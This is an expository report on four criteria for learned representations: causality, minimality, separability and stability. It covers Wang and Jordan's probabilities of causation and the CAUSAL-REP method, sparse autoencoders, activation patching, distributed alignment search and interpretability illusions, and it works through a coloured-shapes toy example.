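# Causality, minimality, separability and stability as criteria for learned representations

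## Representations, features and the four questions asked of them

In machine learning, a representation is the set of numbers that a model computes from an input on the way to its output. An image classifier, for example, turns pixels into hundreds or thousands of intermediate values and computes its answer from those. Training determines how these values are computed, and it rewards only correct answers. Someone who wants to explain the classifier, or to change its behaviour by editing the representation, must therefore first find parts of the representation that mean something, and then needs standards for judging the parts they propose.

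Four standards for learned representations recur in the literature: causality, minimality, separability and stability. Researchers in different fields have given each term several precise meanings, some of which conflict. A toy example with two variables is enough to introduce most of the concepts needed to define them.

### Representations, factors and features

In this report, X is the input, Z is the representation, and Y is the label to be predicted from Z. The encoder maps X to Z. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, treat the encoder as deterministic, Z = f(X), so the same image always yields the same Z. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, let the encoder add randomness, which makes information quantities easier to compute. A language model has no single Z because each layer computes its own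 activations, so researchers have to choose which layer to study. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call the raw values "activations" and use "representation" only for the result of mapping those values into coordinates where structure may be easier to see.

A factor is a property of the world or the data that varies across inputs, such as the shape of an object, the lighting in a photograph or the language of a sentence. A feature is a part of a representation that someone proposes as meaningful. It may be a single coordinate, a direction (a weighted sum of coordinates) or a subspace spanned by several directions.

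In practice, researchers use "feature" in more than one sense. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it can mean a neuron or direction inside a model, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Researchers who use "feature" for the vehicle still disagree about what qualifies. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature, even if its meaning has yet to be established. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, require that a feature's activation predict a concept and also be causally relevant to it. A direction that correlates perfectly with a concept but that the model never uses is therefore a feature only under the first definition. This looser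 definition is more convenient when researchers are testing for causal relevance.

### Shape and colour

Take a collection of pictures, each showing one object. Shape s is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Colour c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Each value turns up equally often, shape and colour agree in 90% of the pictures, and the label equals the shape. Here are four representations that an encoder might compute:

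| Shape s | Colour c | Share of pictures | Shape alone | Colour alone | Both (s, c) | Mixture (2s+c, s+2c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | (3, 3) |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) |

Relying on colour alone is like the shortcuts that real networks learn. In Wang and Jordan's example, the pictures show animals, and grass in the background is correlated with dogs. A network that detects grass predicts "dog" well on that collection, but grass is generally of little use on a different one.

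The problem with the mixture is harder to state, because the mixture loses no information. Twice its first coordinate minus its second equals 3s, and twice its second minus its first equals 3c. But changing a red square to a blue one changes both coordinates, from (3, 3) to (1, −1), and changing the red square to a red circle also changes both, to (−1, 1). Each coordinate depends on both factors. Researchers call such a representation entangled, and its opposite disentangled.

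### Looking for a factor: probes and bits

Researchers usually look for a factor in a representation by training a probe, a small model that predicts the factor from Z. The probe is often just a weighted sum with a threshold. Such a probe predicts shape without error from the mixture. A probe for shape is still right 90% of the time when its input is the representation built from colour alone.

Barez and colleagues describe a common safeguard called a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe may be flexible enough to fit anything. A control task would not detect the problem with the coloured shapes, which lies in the correlation between shape and colour rather than in the probe. Random labels would give an accuracy of about 50%, leaving a reassuring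 gap of 40 points.

Mutual information expresses the same situation in bits. The entropy H(A) measures uncertainty about a variable A, and a variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(A;B) is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once B is known:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Before anyone looks at the colour, the label is uncertain by 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. Colour therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the label, where shape carries the full bit. (An accuracy of 90% sounds much closer to perfect than that.)

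Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, and it does not change under any reversible recoding. "Both" and the mixture therefore carry the same amount of information about everything, so any score computed only from the information in the whole of Z gives them the same value, however entangled one of them is.

### Setting a variable instead of watching it

Information is symmetric and causation is not. To express the difference one needs a structural causal model, which gives for each variable a rule that computes it from its direct causes and some random disturbance. One such model for the pictures has a hidden design, chosen by coin toss. The shape copies the design, the colour copies it too but flips one time in ten, and the label copies the shape. An intervention, written do(·), replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and lets everything downstream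 follow. Then

P(Y = +1 | c = +1) = 0.9, but P(Y = +1 | do(c = +1)) = 0.5.

Among pictures that happen to be red, 90% have the label "square". Paint every picture red, and half of them still show circles.

The second number depends on the model and can't be calculated from the table alone. Suppose instead that the colour was chosen first and the shape was then set to match it nine times in ten. The percentages in the table would be the same, but setting the colour to red would now produce 90% squares. Observation alone seldom settles a causal question because different causal models can produce the same data.

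Interventions inside a network are easy, since an experimenter can overwrite any activation and run the remaining layers as usual. Joshi and colleagues write this as do(h := h̃), where h is the representation at a chosen layer and h̃ is the new value. Interventions on what a picture shows take more care, because Z is computed from X and cannot change while X stays fixed. Wang and Jordan therefore define "turning on" the grass as changing the pixels until the grass appears, while holding the picture's underlying design constant.

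Joshi and colleagues classify claims about models using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a single case, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer. Showing that changing the layer changes the refusals requires an intervention, and even that result covers only the conditions tested and does not identify a unique refusal mechanism.

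### When features outnumber dimensions

The toy example has two factors and two coordinates. Language models seem to represent many more factors per coordinate, and single neurons in them often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network encodes more features than its representation has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

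An example in two dimensions shows how that could work. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows set 120 degrees apart can represent three features. If only the first feature is active, the reading along each of the other two arrows is −0.5 instead of 0, and a threshold at zero removes this error. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and none of the features can be recovered. The scheme works as long as few features are active at the same time. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large language models do this. They cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

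If superposition holds, the individual coordinates are the wrong place to look for features, and one has to find the directions first. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for this. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a list z of coefficients, several times longer than h and mostly zero. Its decoder D multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds up the results. In the standard form, training minimises

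‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets the balance. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise training could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the directions to compensate, which lowers the penalty and makes nothing sparser.

An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, together with the part of the encoder that determines when it is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" in this sense and treats the relation between features and human concepts as a separate question. That seems right, because the training objective does not include labels, factors or the model's behaviour. Training produces a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but, as Joshi and colleagues note,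 this does not show that no other set would.

### The four questions

Does the feature make a difference? This is causality, and one tests it by changing the feature and seeing whether something downstream changes too.

A representation is minimal if it carries only the information needed for the task, so minimality can't be judged until the task is specified. If the task is to predict shape, the representation that encodes both shape and colour isn't minimal, because colour is unnecessary. If the task also includes predicting colour, that information is no longer surplus.

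Separability concerns whether a representation keeps distinct factors apart. The mixture fails this test if we look at its coordinates, although a probe can still recover the two factors. Stability concerns whether a feature stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the lighting in the photograph, the wording of a user's request, or the random seed used to train the network. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes are irrelevant.

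Each question is still ambiguous in two ways. First, one can compare a representation with factors in the world or with the computation inside the model. If a network has learned the colour shortcut, colour affects its output but not the true label, so "is colour causal?" has two correct answers. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same ambiguity in a dispute over Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One version respects the correlations between inputs, and the other breaks them by intervention. They argue that neither is right in general, and a different version did better in each of their two applications, credit risk and biological discovery.

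Comparing a representation with the world also requires knowing what the factors are. Causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover the hidden variables behind a dataset, assumes that such variables exist and generated the data. Nobody has a list of true concepts to compare a language model's representations with.

The other ambiguity is whether a criterion applies to a whole representation or to a single feature. In the representation (s, c), the shape coordinate is minimal by itself, but the pair is not. With causality, the whole representation can pass the test while each feature fails it. If a representation stores the shape twice, as (s, s), and the model can use either copy, then deleting one changes nothing. A test of single features would therefore find that neither copy matters, even though deleting both destroys the prediction.

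### Where such lists come from

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) listed ten general assumptions about the world in a section titled "What makes a representation good?" They included smoothness, sparsity, a hierarchy of explanatory factors, and the slow change of important properties over time. The assumptions were meant to guide the design of learning algorithms, not to test trained networks, and the three acknowledged that how to turn them into a training objective was an open question. They also distinguished invariant features, which discard variation irrelevant to the task, from disentangled features, which keep the variation and separate the factors behind it. Since nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up, they advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

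Later information-theoretic lists of criteria, by contrast, favor discarding information. Achille and Soatto want a representation to be sufficient for one task, minimal, invariant to nuisances and maximally disentangled. Wang and Jordan recast part of this list in causal terms, with non-spuriousness, efficiency and disentanglement as the desired properties.

The four names used here come from Seddik and Fard (2026), *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, a study of language models that reason in internal vectors instead of written steps. The list is worded generally, but Seddik and Fard derive each property from a claim that developers make for such vectors, for example that a vector can stand in for the text it replaces. Barez and colleagues (2026), writing about interpretability methods in general, propose five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity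 and human interpretability. Only causality and stability appear on both lists. Seddik and Fard deliberately leave out human interpretability because they consider it a property of the observer.

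## Causal relevance, first sense: the feature causes the label

Causal relevance can mean that a feature affects the true label or that it affects the model's output. The first sense comes mainly from Wang and Jordan. They distinguish causes of a label, such as a dog's face, from mere correlates, such as the grass around the dog, by asking whether the label would change if someone altered that part of the picture.

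### A causal model of a labelled picture

In Wang and Jordan's model, an unobserved design C and random noise determine a picture's pixels X₁, …, Xₘ. An annotator then looks at the pixels and assigns the label Y. The design makes the pixels correlate with one another but affects the label only through them, and nothing else influences both the pixels and the label. These assumptions are plausible if annotators describe what they see, whatever the picture's maker intended.

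The representation Z = f(X) is a description of X, not a variable in this model, and it influences the label because X does. The rules of a structural causal model include random disturbances, and f has none. Z also cannot be an effect of X, because it cannot change while the pixels stay fixed, or a cause of X, because changing the pixels can change it.

What does it mean to intervene on a description? One can remove a dog's face from a photograph by erasing the dog or by turning its head away, and the annotator may react differently to the two. Wang and Jordan use the functional interventions of Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, whose example is setting the total dose of a drug without fixing each individual dose. To set f(X) to z, one keeps the design and draws the pixels at random from the pictures that this design could have produced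 with f(X) = z:

P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = E_C[ E_X′[ P(Y | X′) ] ]

Here X′ is a redrawn picture and E is an average, first over the redraws for one design and then over designs. The draw follows the proportions in the collection, so the answer depends on the collection. If most pictures without a dog's face show dogs looking away, annotators still write "dog", so the face isn't necessary for the label. The face is necessary if the faceless pictures contain no dogs. Wang and Jordan concede that a high causal score therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions on a different population of pictures.

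### Sufficiency and necessity

Write Y(Z = z) for the label a picture would have if its representation had the value z. Wang and Jordan then define three probabilities:

PS = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y)

PN = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y)

PNS = P(Y(Z = z) = y and Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often the label appears when the feature is added to pictures that have neither the feature nor the label. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog produces the label "dog", but adding grass does not. Wang and Jordan call this kind of sufficiency non-spuriousness.

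PN, the probability of necessity, instead measures how often the label disappears when the feature is removed from pictures that have both. Wang and Jordan call this efficiency. The combined feature "dog face and four legs" has a low PN because removing one leg removes the feature but leaves a dog in the picture.

PNS is the probability that the label would respond in both directions. It is a weighted sum of the other two:

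PNS = P(Z = z, Y = y) · PN + P(Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y) · PS

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, defined all three quantities for a cause and an effect that each take two values. Applications include deciding in court whether an exposure caused a disease. Wang and Jordan extend the quantities to representations with many values. "Z ≠ z" then covers many alternatives, so they draw one at random, with probability proportional to its frequency.

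### The coloured shapes again

In the shape-and-colour example, the label is the object's shape. If the feature is "red" and the label is "square", painting the blue circles red leaves them circles, so PS = 0. Painting the red squares blue leaves them squares, so PN = 0, and PNS is also 0. Colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy but has no causal relevance to it. If the feature is shape instead, turning a circle into a square always changes the label, and so does the reverse, so all three probabilities are 1.

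The representation that holds both shape and colour lies in between. For a red square, setting the pair to its value always produces the right label, so PS = 1. The alternatives are blue squares, red circles and blue circles, in the ratio 5:5:45. In 5 cases out of 55 the alternative is still a square, so PN = 50/55 ≈ 0.91. For a blue square, PN is only 50/95 ≈ 0.53, because most squares are red and the alternative is therefore more often still a square. Including the superfluous colour lowers the efficiency, but by an amount that varies oddly from picture to picture.

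Wang and Jordan therefore also score each coordinate while holding the others fixed. Colour then scores 0 and shape scores 1, which is much easier to interpret. However, this conditional score requires coordinates that can vary separately. The mixture (2s+c, s+2c) takes only four values, each with a different first coordinate, so holding the first coordinate at 3 leaves only one possible value for the second in the data.

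### What observations can reveal

PNS compares two labels for one picture, of which at most one exists. It is a counterfactual quantity, so even perfect experiments may not determine it. They do give a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

The two sides are equal if adding the feature never removes the label. Wang and Jordan work with this lower bound throughout.

When labels are noisy, the lower bound can leave the true PNS uncertain. Suppose the label matches the shape in only 75% of cases, for squares and circles alike. The lower bound on PNS for shape is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and Tian and Pearl's upper bound is 0.75. The true value is 0.5 if a quarter of the pictures always receive the label "square" and another quarter always receive "circle", whatever their shape. It is 0.75 if a quarter of the pictures always receive the wrong label. *Probabilities of Causation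 in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) allows the labelling itself to be random, so the same picture could receive a different label each time. With no hidden variables, this gives a third value, 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. Experiments can't distinguish these three cases because their results would be the same in each.

The lower bound still requires interventions, but researchers usually have only a dataset. Subtracting the observed frequencies for colour gives P(Y = +1 | c = +1) − P(Y = +1 | c = −1) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is badly wrong. The right comparison holds the shape fixed. In both colours, squares have the label +1 and circles have −1, so the difference within each shape is 0.

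This correction relies on two conditions. The first is no confounding between object and label, meaning that no hidden factor influences both the picture and the label. The second is positivity, meaning that whenever a value of the variable held fixed has a positive probability, each value of the feature must have a positive probability alongside it. Here the blue squares and red circles satisfy positivity. They make up only 10% of the pictures, and all the evidence against colour comes from them.

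Now suppose shape and colour always agree. The blue squares and red circles disappear, and "the label equals the shape" and "the label equals the colour" both fit the data exactly. So does any rule αs + (1 − α)c. Puli and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a similar regression. The PNS of colour is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, and more pictures of the same kind will not resolve the ambiguity.

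### Pictures with thousands of pixels

Real images come close to this hopeless case. Neighbouring pixels nearly determine one another, so natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If one pixel xⱼ always equals some function g of the others, then adding any multiple of xⱼ − g to a prediction rule changes its output only on images that break this equality, and no such image has been observed.

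This also explains why Wang and Jordan adjust at all. Their model has no confounding between picture and label, so for a binary label the ideal representation would be the single number E[Y | X], the expected label given the pixels. But the data determine this number only on the slice, and changing a feature may move the picture off it.

Their solution rests on three assumptions. The pixels must determine the design C, which they call pinpointability. The representation may depend only on a subset of pixels that can take every combination of values (observability). And those pixels must still be able to vary in every way after one fixes C, which is positivity again. Under these assumptions ordinary data suffice:

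P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫ P(Y | f(X) = z, C) P(C) dC

The assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because if the whole picture determines C, the whole picture cannot vary freely once C is fixed. Only features that depend on a few pixels, preferably far apart, are likely to satisfy them. In Wang and Jordan's toy case, every variable is a copy of X₁ plus a little independent noise. C then captures X₁, which leaves only the noise for the representation to use.

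This can discard the feature one is looking for. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that if a necessary and sufficient feature also drives the correlations among pixels, their method absorbs it into C and misses it. The coloured shapes are an example. Shape copies the hidden design exactly, so it has no variation left after adjusting for the design, and a method that recovered the design would discard shape. Colour would still vary, but it has no effect on the label, so the method would find nothing useful. Similarly, Wang and Jordan show that when a genuine and a spurious feature agree perfectly, both are functions of C. The method then excludes both, which at least avoids selecting the spurious one.

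### CAUSAL-REP

CAUSAL-REP is Wang and Jordan's algorithm for learning representations with a high PNS. It first fits a probabilistic factor model, which explains the many pixels by a few hidden variables, and uses the estimated hidden values as C. If the estimates are too uncertain, pinpointability fails and the procedure stops. Otherwise it searches for the encoder f that maximises

Σⱼ log PNS_low(fⱼ | the other features) + λR

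where PNS_low is the lower bound and R is a penalty:

R = (1/d) Σⱼ log(1 − R²ⱼ) − α‖W‖²

Here d is the number of features, R²ⱼ is the share of feature j's variance that C explains, and W holds the encoder's weights. The first part of R falls steeply when C almost determines a feature, which would violate positivity. The second part keeps the weights small, in the hope that the encoder will rely on few pixels. A squared penalty rarely makes weights zero, so this encourages observability without enforcing it. The last step is to train an ordinary predictor on f(X) alone.

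If the label is a linear function of the features and C, the score for feature j becomes roughly

(1/2σ²) Σᵢ βⱼ² (fⱼ(xᵢ) − mean of fⱼ)²

where βⱼ is the feature's regression coefficient and σ² the noise variance. In practice, then, the algorithm favours features that keep a large coefficient when C is in the same regression. The derivation uses the approximation exp(x) ≈ 1 + x twice. One use requires certain quantities to be near 0, and the other requires their difference to be near 1. The resulting score is a reasonable heuristic, but it's no longer a guaranteed lower bound on anything.

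### How well it works

Wang and Jordan first simulated two correlated binary features, Z₁ and Z₂, with a label that copies Z₁ but is flipped 20% of the time. With Z₁ held fixed, the PNS bound correctly marks Z₂ as spurious. Without that adjustment, the score of Z₂ rises as the correlation grows, although changing Z₂ would never change the label. They find this intuitive, since Z₂ becomes a better surrogate for Z₁. But the causal definition was supposed to exclude good surrogates, so the score computed with Z₁ held fixed is the more trustworthy of the two.

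The image experiments used Colored MNIST, with handwritten 3s and 8s coloured red or green. In training, colour is correlated with the digit to an adjustable degree. The test set reverses this relationship, so a model that relies on colour does badly. Because 25% of the labels were flipped, accuracy is limited to 75%. The factor model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into a few hidden random variables, in this case 64. CAUSAL-REP stayed close to the 75% limit at all levels of correlation and beat an ordinary network once the correlation exceeded 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, changing the number of hidden variables from 16 to 256 made little difference.

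The results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, are much weaker. Wang and Jordan used 5,000 training and 5,000 test pictures and paired each target attribute with a spurious one. In five of the seven pairs, the correlation was near 0.8 in training and near −0.8 in the test. CAUSAL-REP scored 52% to 59% on these pairs, against 50% to 57% for an ordinary network. The gains were 1 to 3 points per pair, roughly the size of the reported spread or smaller. The other two pairs had goatee and moustache as targets and "male" as the spurious attribute. CAUSAL-REP scored 73% and 79% on them, and the ordinary network about 56%, but the plain autoencoder representation did better than both, at 87% and 86%. Only men in the sample had moustaches or goatees, so positivity failed.

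In the text experiments, Wang and Jordan inserted the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" into positive Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp reviews. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, ranked these words among its most informative and lost accuracy when the test reviews lacked them. CAUSAL-REP ignored them and stayed stable. Some of the phrases it chose instead are sensible, such as "love this camera", but the Tripadvisor list also includes "front door" and "yogurt". On three further collections, two of film reviews and one of Kindle reviews, they compared accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy on test sets designed to expose spurious words:

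| Dataset | Logistic regression, ordinary test | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary test | Logistic regression, spurious-word test | CAUSAL-REP, spurious-word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

The gain on the harder test is real in all three cases, but on Kindle the score on the ordinary test drops by 23 points. Someone who expects new data to resemble the old would be better off with logistic regression.

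### Do labels depend only on the object?

All of this assumes that the picture alone determines the label, apart from noise. ImageNet, a well-known image collection in machine learning, violates this assumption. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of each class and used the search term as the proposed label before any annotator saw the picture. Annotators only confirmed that an object of that class was present. The search term is therefore a confounder, because it influenced both which pictures entered the collection and which labels they received.

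Tsipras and colleagues had people relabel 10,000 ImageNet pictures and found 2,156 with objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label, yet models still predicted the official label far better than chance. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform, and models probably learned that uniforms go with that label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 2012 validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that 33.3% of the pictures should have more than one label.

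Reviews are a harder case because the person who writes the text usually also chooses the star rating. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish three ways a sentiment label can arise. The writer may choose a rating and then justify it, the writer may describe the experience and then rate it, or a separate annotator may infer the rating from the text. Only the third clearly fits Wang and Jordan's model. In the first, the label causes the text, and in the second, the writer's memory of the experience may influence both the text and the label.

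Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how common the first two are. They assumed that a considered rating resembles the average sentiment of all the review's sentences, and that a snap rating resembles the average of its most intense sentence and its last. By this measure, the text led to the rating in 56% of Yelp reviews and 54% of Amazon reviews, and the rating led to the text in the rest. This is weak evidence for the exact shares, because nobody asked the writers, and the method assigns every review to whichever pattern fits better, so an uninformative measure could also produce a split near 50–50. Still, there is no good reason to assume that all reviews belong to one type, although *CausalSent* (2025), a more recent sentiment method, also assumes that a writer's intent affects the label only through the text.

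Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the training penalty needed to remove a model's dependence on irrelevant features depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Wang and Jordan leave the second case to future work, but their review experiment contains an instance of it, since the positive label determined which reviews received the extra words. CAUSAL-REP still handled those words well, so it can sometimes work where its justification doesn't apply.

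### One dataset or several

Most causal methods for avoiding spurious features start from several datasets, called environments, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If shape and colour agree only 60% of the time in a second collection of coloured shapes, the share of squares among red objects drops from 90% to 60%. This shows that colour is unreliable, while shape predicts the label perfectly in both collections. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies this approach to models that score chatbot answers. Its proof that the relevant factor can be recovered assumes that environments differ only in how the spurious factors behave.

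Wang and Jordan's method needs just one dataset, which is a large practical advantage, but it relies on the factor model and the positivity assumption. The two approaches can also be combined. In *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) point out that a necessary but insufficient cause can be perfectly stable across environments and still predict poorly, so they train for a high PNS as well. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) applies PNS to models that learn new classes over time.

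A second environment is most valuable where positivity fails. If shape and colour are perfectly correlated in the first collection, no analysis of that collection can separate them, but a few blue squares in the second are enough to do so.

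## Causal relevance, second sense: the feature causes the model's output

Wang and Jordan's probabilities give colour a score of 0. But someone who wants to explain or correct a network that has learned the colour shortcut still has to find out how changing the colour feature inside the model affects the output.

### Information that a network never uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the feature causes the model's output. Suppose a network represents each of the coloured shapes as a pair (s, c), where s is the shape and c is the colour, and outputs only s. A probe can read the colour from c without error, and could do so even if shape and colour were independent, but overwriting c never changes the output.

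Real networks can hold a lot of information they don't use. Each layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, contains a block called an MLP, which expands the activations to 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 numbers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that this matrix must send a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. A probe on the 3,072 numbers can read information in that subspace, even though that information can't affect the rest of the network.

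In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) share Makelov et al.'s distrust of correlations, though the two groups disagree on much else. Wu, Geiger and colleagues cite a test of explanations that GPT-4 wrote for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. In that test, some neurons whose activations correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used the concept.

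### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation means removing a feature, usually by setting its value to zero, and measuring how the output changes. But zero doesn't always mean the feature is absent. If a coordinate is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, zero is halfway between them, and no picture produces it.

Steering adds a feature or strengthens it, either by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations or by fixing its coefficient at a chosen value. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but the chosen value may be far from anything the model normally computes, and the intervention may also affect other concepts.

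The interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes its value from the model itself. The experimenter runs the model on a source input and saves the feature's value, then runs it on a base input with the saved value inserted. In Makelov and colleagues' example, the source is a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and the base is one about the Colosseum. If the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", the inserted activations matter for recalling the location. For a feature that is a direction v of length one, the new activation vector is

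h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The formula replaces the reading along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was.

In the network that represents the pictures as (s, c), let the base be a red circle, (−1, +1), and the source a blue square, (+1, −1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (+1, +1), and the answer changes to "square". Replacing only the second gives (−1, −1), and the answer remains "circle", so this network uses shape and not colour.

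A swap that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the feature. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter disturbs the usual ones.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers usually want to know what a feature contributes to a computation, not only that it contributes something. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four input vectors. The answer is "true" if the equalities x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. One algorithm checks each equality and then compares the results.

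For example, suppose the base input has an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, so the answer is "false", and the source input has an unequal left pair. If the algorithm's variable for the left equality takes its value from the source, both equalities are false and the answer becomes "true". If a feature of the network encodes the left equality, replacing its value with the one from the source should also change the network's answer to "true".

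Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) says that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect on the network and the algorithm. Wu and colleagues limit this to the interventions actually performed, which is all an experiment can support.

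The score is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which requires a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then applying τ always gives the same result as applying τ and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The map must also reach every state of the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that several versions of the theory share this consistency rule. They also propose a stricter version, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network.

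Separate groups of neurons are too much to ask for if features are directions spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). It works as follows:

1. Rotate the activations at a chosen layer and assign some of the new coordinates to each variable of the algorithm.
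2. Swap a variable's coordinates between a base and a source input, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the leftover coordinates as meant for activity that has no effect on the behaviour in question. In the original method, the researcher must also choose how many coordinates each variable gets, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes this choice part of the learning.

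Suppose a network recovers shape from the mixture (2s+c, s+2c) by computing twice the first coordinate minus the second. DAS can rotate one axis onto the direction (2, −1), and the value along that axis depends only on shape. Replacing a red circle's value with a blue square's changes the vector from (−1, 1) to (1.4, −0.2), and the network answers "square", as it should. However, no picture produces the vector (1.4, −0.2), because the blue square's value along this axis never occurs together with the red circle's value along the other axis.

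Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on equality and one on lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". They could split the entailment representation into representations of the individual words, but they couldn't do this with the equality representation. A perfect alignment therefore didn't show whether the network represented a relation or just the two words in it.

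### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that the network may not use a subspace found in this way at all. Their argument uses only two coordinates. Coordinate a varies with the input but doesn't affect anything downstream, so it is causally disconnected. Coordinate b would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every input, so it is dormant.

Let the base have the activations (−1, 0) and the source (+1, 0). Swapping a alone gives (+1, 0), which changes nothing because nothing reads a. Swapping b alone replaces 0 with 0. Now swap along the diagonal (1, 1), or (1/√2, 1/√2) at length one. The reading along it is −1/√2 for the base and +1/√2 for the source, and the difference is √2. Adding √2 times the direction moves the base by (1, 1):

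(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Coordinate b is now 1. The variation in a has activated b, and the output changes, although b never carries any information on a real input.

Makelov and colleagues add a third coordinate, which carries the signal. Their network turns a number x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. With x = −1 and a source of +1, the diagonal swap changes (−1, 0, −1) into (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = +1. Swapping the third coordinate gives the same output, so behaviour alone does not distinguish the unused diagonal from the coordinate the network uses.

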